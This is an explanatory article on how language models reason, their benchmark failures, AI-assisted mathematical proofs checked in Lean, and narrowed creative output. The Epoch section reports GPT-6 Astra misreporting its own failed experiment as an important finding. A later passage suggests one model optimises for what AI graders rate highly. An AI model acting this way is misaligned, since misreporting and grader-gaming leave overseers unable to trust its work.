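Written reasoning matters so much to language models because they can do only a limited amount of computing before producing each token. They get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, and by making, checking and revising many attempts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better at unfamiliar games when its harness kept a full record of its earlier reasoning. In October and November 2026, AI settled three famous problems in mathematics and computer science, although well-known studies had concluded as recently as 2025 that such systems could not really reason.

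### The limit on answering at once

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 used all 96 of its layers whether the next token was the end of a nursery rhyme or the answer to a long sum. A layer can do many calculations at once, but those calculations can only use results from earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take when each step depends on the one before.

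Suppose a toy network has three layers, each of which can do one step of arithmetic, and a user asks it for

((7 × 3 − 5) × 4 + 6) / 10

The first layer computes 21, the second 16 and the third 64. The network then has to answer with two steps of the calculation left. Wider layers would not help, because the network can't add 6 to 64 until it has computed 64.

If the network writes "7 × 3 = 21" instead of answering immediately, the software adds that text to the input and runs the network again. The next run can use the 21, and after a few more runs the network reaches the correct answer, 7. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought. In a network with 96 layers, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning allows up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 96. A longer prompt does not lengthen this sequence, because the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel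 through the same 96 layers.

Real networks are less tidy, since they may need several layers for one step and have memorised many common sums, but the limit still applies. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines this limit and proves that, with enough written steps, the type of network used in language models can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

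In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a prompt containing eight worked examples. The model solved about 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers.

### More attempts and more checking

PaLM copied the style of its examples. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write much longer chains of reasoning, in which they check their work and go back when an approach fails. Checking matters because the chance of an error grows with each step. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the solution is right only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). If the model also notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time and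 the solution 82% of the time.

Software can also run a model many times and choose among the results. Taking the most common answer works well when the wrong answers differ from one another, but fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. A reliable checker works much better because only one attempt has to be correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including a correct solution.

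*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, then jumped mainly because systems used more computing on each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle, and the cost fell largely because it ran fewer attempts in parallel. Poetiq, a company, reached 54% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $30 per puzzle with a system that repeatedly revised Gemini 3 Pro's programs. A network with only 7 million parameters also benefited from revision, scoring 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly improving its answer.

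Vahdati and colleagues still saw a fundamental weakness in how AI systems combine several rules, because every type of system scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The winning scores in the 2026 contest suggest that this weakness is much less fundamental than they thought.

### The kiwi problem

The best-known evidence of weak reasoning came from two studies by researchers at Apple. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added a clause irrelevant to the answer.

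Irrelevant details in a math problem have cut models' scores by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points. In an example from The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185.

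Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi error fits that explanation, since "but 5 of them" usually means subtraction in a school problem. Memorised questions had also inflated other scores. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. But Mirzadeh's team did not test people on the altered problems. Pupils learn to expect that every number in a word problem matters, so some would probably subtract the small kiwis too.

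### Fifteen discs

Apple's second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move *n* discs, the player first has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves,

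*M*(*n*) = 2 × *M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the work, and 15 discs need 32,767 moves.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this failure began at around eight to ten discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt did not help. Margondai and colleagues cite this "complete accuracy collapse" as part of a wider human advantage on unfamiliar problems, but note that it is contested.

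Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days. He argued that the models failed because a full list of moves for 15 discs would not fit within their limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models had written that they were stopping to save space. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one for 15 discs. He also found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that the researchers had counted models as failing when they did not solve them.

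The table tests the first objection, assuming that a model needs about ten tokens to write a move and gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 6 in a quadrillion |

Lack of room explains the failures at 13 discs and above, but a list of moves for ten discs would have fitted easily. Most of the failures with fewer discs could come from occasional slips, because one wrong move spoils the whole list. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably slip too. Slips would also explain why including the method in the prompt didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't prevent careless mistakes. They don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

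Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system prompted a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The prompts supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a system can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but not that it can discover one.

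### From contest problems to open ones

Mathematics offers harder tests of discovery. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Margondai and colleagues point out that experts first had to translate the problems into formal language and that the systems took days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 while working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

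Those problems were new but had solutions known to the people who set them, whereas by autumn 2026 AI was solving problems that nobody had solved before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

**The Unique Games Conjecture.** On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of this conjecture about problems that are hard for computers to solve even approximately. The problems involve a large set of variables, each with *k* possible values. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. A computer can easily check whether some assignment satisfies every rule by trying values for one variable and following the consequences. The conjecture concerns rules that conflict slightly. It says that, for any small fraction *ε* and a large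 enough *k*, it is NP-hard to distinguish a set of rules in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − *ε* of them from one in which no assignment satisfies more than *ε*. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most researchers believe have none.

If that belief is right, the theorem shows that several known approximation methods are the best possible. One of these methods divides a network into two groups and is guaranteed to cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best division would. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, examined the proof's main construction. Calling it an AI proof leaves open how much OpenAI's staff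 directed the search.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem of setting each of *n* variables to true or false so that a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" is satisfied. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Better methods have reduced this to about 1.3<sup>*n*</sup>, which for 100 variables means about 250 billion steps instead of a 31-digit number of them. According to the hypothesis, this improvement has a limit, and for some number *c* above 1, every method needs at least *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps on the hardest cases.

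OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in a proof released on October 26. For any *c* above 1, the new method solves 3-SAT problems with *n* variables in fewer than *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. That can still be far too many steps in practice, and whether P equals NP remains an open question. OpenAI's proof came with a computer check in Lean. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. According to Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have taken the idea from OpenAI's published proof.

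### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that every *s* for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine the error in a smooth formula for the number of primes up to a given number. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula is off by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

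In the summer of 2026, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the attempt accidentally produced a useful related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

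Alpöge described who did what in a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. He chose the direction. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. The work started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system.

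Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats such as the double zero of *x*<sup>2</sup> at 0. If each of *N* solutions counts *m* times, then *N* × *m* can't exceed *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*, and a larger *m* gives a tighter limit. Calculus detects repeated zeros by taking slopes, but whole numbers have no slopes. Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge said that this and many of Claude's other contributions left him in awe.

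Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the two to a very skilful jockey on a really fast horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

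### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier results by a fixed rule, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, one writes the number as 2*k* and its square as 2 × 2*k*<sup>2</sup>, and Lean checks that the algebra is valid and that the result has the required form. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

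Lean cannot check whether the theorem someone has proved is the one they meant to prove. A small mistake in a definition can make a hard problem easy, and an extra assumption can hide the difficult part. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that reviewers had recently found such flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers ruled this out in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

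1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the raw proof, including Lean's own kernel.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

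Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no person yet fully understood it. But the proof was long partly because of how Claude wrote it. By November 25 there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which Michael Rubinstein discusses in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

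### Why proofs suit these systems

The Tower of Hanoi table shows how mistakes add up over a long chain of steps when nothing catches them. If a proof needs 1,000 smaller results, called lemmas, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.004%. If Lean checks every lemma as the model writes it, the model can retry the ten or so that fail. The length of the proof then affects the amount of computation much more than the reliability.

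Lean also reduces how much a model has to remember. Once the model has proved a lemma, it can use the result without rereading the proof. It can also build on results in Mathlib, and *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that each result researchers add to the library makes later work faster. Because a checker can supply verifiable rewards, developers can use it to train models on this kind of work as well as to filter the results.

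Lean verification has also become part of how people work with AI. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, held back one of their results in September because the verification had not finished.

### How far the ability extends

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat reasoning from their training data, since no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to memorise. The results also refute any general claim that models collapse on long problems, at least when the system can catch its errors. Alpöge's guidance leaves some doubt about how well Claude would have done alone, but the 3-SAT algorithm needed no such guidance. The results don't settle how original the ideas were, since a proof can be hard to find even if it mostly combines known methods.

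It is much less certain that the same ability carries over to other kinds of problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that they don't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove famous theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both views could be right, because software can't check a seating plan the way it checks a proof, and the guests' complaints come too late for another attempt.

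The published results also leave out most of the failures, so they show which problems a system can solve with enough attempts but not how often its reasoning is right. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs and publish the one that Lean verifies, but a doctor or a manager often has to act on the first answer.

Forecasting is a useful comparison because it requires reasoning, but the answers can't be checked immediately. According to Mowshowitz, when someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its largest mistake was to overlook that the person might be asking because somebody already had a proof. People did badly too. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Claude lacked inside information,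 but it was also far too confident in its answer.

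## Where models still fail at easy questions and professional work

In the same months that AI proved famous conjectures, the leading models sometimes miscounted objects in a picture, and none met one employer's standard on a set of ordinary research tasks. Mistakes on easy questions are now rare. But most paid work takes many steps, so even rare mistakes can spoil it, and few kinds of work have a checker like Lean to catch them.

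### An exam made of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. The Google researchers collected widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions of each kind. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple sums, everyday physics or instructions to leave something out.

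The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%. When they had to be right across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Another model scored only 18.6% on this stricter measure, although it solved nearly every family at least once. So the models mostly had the necessary skill but did not apply it every time.

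Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

The way the researchers chose the questions makes the models look worse than they would in everyday use. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably below 2% to 4%. Models have also improved since the researchers chose the questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months.

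Choosing questions that models fail can also favor questions whose official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible answers. This is unlikely to be a serious problem in the easier exam, because each of the five best models gave the expected answer at least once in every family.

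### Whether to walk to the car wash

Models can miss something obvious even when there is no picture to misread. In a question that spread online in early 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash about 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that chatbots frequently recommended walking. One reasoned that starting the car and finding a space would take longer than the walk, apparently answering the more common question of whether such a short trip is worth driving.

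In February 2026, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* compared the models' answers with those of people, 71.5% of whom chose driving. Most of the models did worse. The people were answering optional surveys in phone apps, so some may have tapped a button without thinking. Some readers also found the question ambiguous. One user reported that, among the leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro recommended driving, while GPT-5.2 recommended walking even at a high reasoning setting.

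Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026. A correct answer from one of them would prove little, because the question is now famous. When a user asked about the "Car Wash Test", Google's search AI already described it and explained why models failed it. Kelly and colleagues reduced this problem by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them.

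One Useful Thing's review of Claude Fable 5.2 concluded that unevenness no longer took the form of simple errors. That is nearly true for text but less true for pictures.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

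| Chance of getting each step right | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | under 0.001% | 23 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single questions, but it lets the model take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one reason a model can do very well on short tests and still be unreliable at a day's work.

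The calculation is too pessimistic when a model can find and fix its own mistakes, as a programming agent does when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. Many mistakes are also harmless, such as a typo in a note that nobody else will read.

The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong, because models tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps, and all those steps involve one unusual kind of chart, it will fail every task that includes such a chart, however often it tries, and succeed at all the others.

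*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how often models repeat their own errors by asking them to click on items on a screen. When a model clicked on the wrong place, a second call to the same model repeated the error 64% to 83% of the time. Errors were repeated much less often when the second call went to a different model. For GPT-6.1, the share of errors on which both calls agreed fell from 83% to 39%. Telling a model not to miss anything had no measurable effect on how completely it listed the items in an image.

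A model can also repeat the same wrong answer. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied how a small model with 4 billion parameters read text and other elements on screens. When the model misread an element in one session, it misread it again in another session 73% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the rate would have been 31%. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. Taking the most common of several answers would not remove errors like these.

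Seeing the result of an action doesn't always help either, because a model can misread the result. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. The models' clicks and drags always landed on the intended spot, but misreading the picture caused 57.1% of their failures. On puzzles where a model could watch the effect of each move and adjust, misreading still caused 48 of 63 failures.

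### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find information and use software tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

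Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. The criteria they missed may also have been the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

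Someone still had to check GPT-6 Astra's work. In a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better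 work by people, which makes them poor judges of when their work needs revising.

These averages can understate progress because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

The other weakness is that people grade inconsistently. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of programming work used the same rubric and barely agreed with one another. Some gave different marks when they graded the same work again. A difference of a few points between two models in Epoch's test would therefore mean little, though a 17-point difference is harder to dismiss.

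### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming has better automatic checks than most office work, but code that passes them may still be unusable in a real project. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to measure this difference. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, wrote tasks based on their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. The grading combines automatic tests with rubrics.

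Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that in that version, maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a submission that fails any of them scores zero, even if the rest of the code is excellent. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

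Models are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models five times each on engineering tasks in unfamiliar programs. Out of 699 pairings of a model with a task, the model earned full marks on every run in 26 and zero on every run in 14. The other 94% fell in between. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had different strengths, and their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks.

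*OWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar spread on 26 long engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% across all attempts, and 68.3% when only the best of its eight attempts at each task was counted. A company can get this benefit only if it can tell which attempt is best. At list prices, each attempt cost about $105, so eight would cost about $840.

Some coding scores may overstate what models can do on new work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. Models that did well on the originals did much worse on the altered versions, which suggests that developers had trained them too closely on the familiar tasks.

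### Spreadsheets, legal files and business software

In November 2026, AI models also fell well short of full marks on office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results on AA-AnalystAgent, which tests models on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. One question is how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91% if its mistakes were independent (0.91<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.625), but only 62.5% if it always repeated them. An office could fix many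 errors in the first case by running the model several times, but not in the second.

Legal work can leave less room for error. Harvey LAB-AA, a test based on legal assignments, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains one material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Fable did much better than Astra on Epoch's test, so neither model is better at all office work.

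### Poor perception, missing context and missing checks

Poor perception is the best-supported explanation for mistakes on easy questions about pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that people answer by intuition, such as what someone in a scene can see. Poor perception caused 53% of the failures, missing things that the picture implied but did not show caused 41%, and faulty abstract reasoning caused 5%. When at least five models failed the same question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the failures reflect shared weaknesses more than random error.

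Better reasoning can't easily make up for details that a model missed in the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models had difficulty locating objects, reading text, following movement and understanding space. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra's results, all eight models had got the same 16% of the 2,876 questions wrong in all three runs.

Problems with perception explain little of what went wrong in Epoch's research tasks, however. Missing context may explain more, because an employee knows unwritten things about colleagues, readers and past projects. But more context is not always enough, since Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and the model still produced a crowded chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. GPT-6 Astra could also have learned from its own experiment that the token limit was too low.

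The lack of a clear check in training fits the overall pattern better. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment, as one would expect if models improve fastest at skills that software can grade. Yet *ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows large inconsistencies in programming, so automatic checks do not guarantee reliability.

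A flawed check may make some problems worse. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it would help explain why the model ties with Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but scores 17 points lower when people grade its work.

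### How often people make mistakes

People also make mistakes on easy questions, and on some visual tasks they now do worse than the best models. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about the positions of things in a scene after an imagined movement. On questions such as which object is closer, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2%. On questions that involved judging whether things were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model scored 85.6%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different sets of questions.

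People had particular trouble updating the scene in their heads after a movement. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. On one type of question about depth, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement.

A fair test of AI at work would therefore compare it with people's actual error rates, which few of these benchmarks report. It would also account for how easily someone else can catch the errors. On 91% of the *FlowBench* questions that two people answered, at least one was right, so comparing their answers would expose many mistakes. Running the same model a second time is a weaker safeguard when it repeats most of its first errors, as it did in the clicking test.

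## Originality and variety in creative work

Error rates are of little use for judging creative work, because a story or a research idea has no correct answer to compare it with. "Creative" can also mean that a single piece of work is novel, that a large collection is varied, or that a person is good at choosing which problem or style to pursue. For example, a model's joke may be surprising, but if the model tells every user the same one, its output lacks variety.

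### How tuning narrows a model's answers

A language model's answers are random draws from its probabilities, so unusual ones turn up occasionally. Training on human preferences changes how often. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training under the usual penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities:

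new probability ∝ old probability × *e*<sup>*R*/*β*</sup>

*R* is the reward for an answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model has four metaphors for time, and the people who rate its answers have a slight preference for the familiar ones. The numbers in this table are invented, except those calculated with the formula.

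| Time is like | Reward | Before tuning | After, *β* = 0.2 | After, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a river | 1.0 | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| a thief | 0.8 | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| a weaver | 0.7 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| a glacier | 0.6 | 10% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Chance that two users get the same metaphor | | 35% | 64% | 85% |

Users can partly reverse this by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities. If each metaphor were a single token, a temperature of 1.5 would lower the river metaphor's share from 92% to 80%, but it would also make nonsense more likely.

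*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, a tuned model gives the majority's favourite answer far out of proportion to the majority's share of the population. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally probable before tuning, a standard reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. With *β* at 0.1, the tuned model then gives that answer 98% of the time.

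Raters seem to favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to choose the answer an untuned model considers more probable, even when both answers are equally correct. But the paper also found that some fine-tuned models are more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

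Some repetition comes directly from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of the name Elias and of lighthouses to 3,053 stories it was trained on after pretraining. Preference tuning can also make image generators' output less varied. In a user study in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people judging variety of tone chose the original model 26.7% of the time and two preference-tuned versions 7.7% and 10.3% of the time.

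A tuned model often still contains the answers it rarely gives. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), tuned models asked for a random draw tend to repeat one answer, although they can correctly describe the full range of answers and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains a prompting method that uses this ability, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

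### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists test divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, with open-ended tasks. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear together in text, and calculates how similar each of the 45 pairs is:

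score = 100 × (1 − average similarity)

"Shoes" and "soccer" lower the score, while "rosemary" and "prickle" raise it.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people, collecting 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average, but no model tested up to June 2025 beat the average of the top half of people.

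The models also repeated themselves. "Ocean" appeared in over 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's lists and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A GPT-4 list can therefore look original on its own but not alongside the model's other lists. The comparison is a little unfair, because one model answered 500 times with no memory of its earlier answers, while the human lists came from thousands of different people. But many people use the same model, so they will see this repetition.

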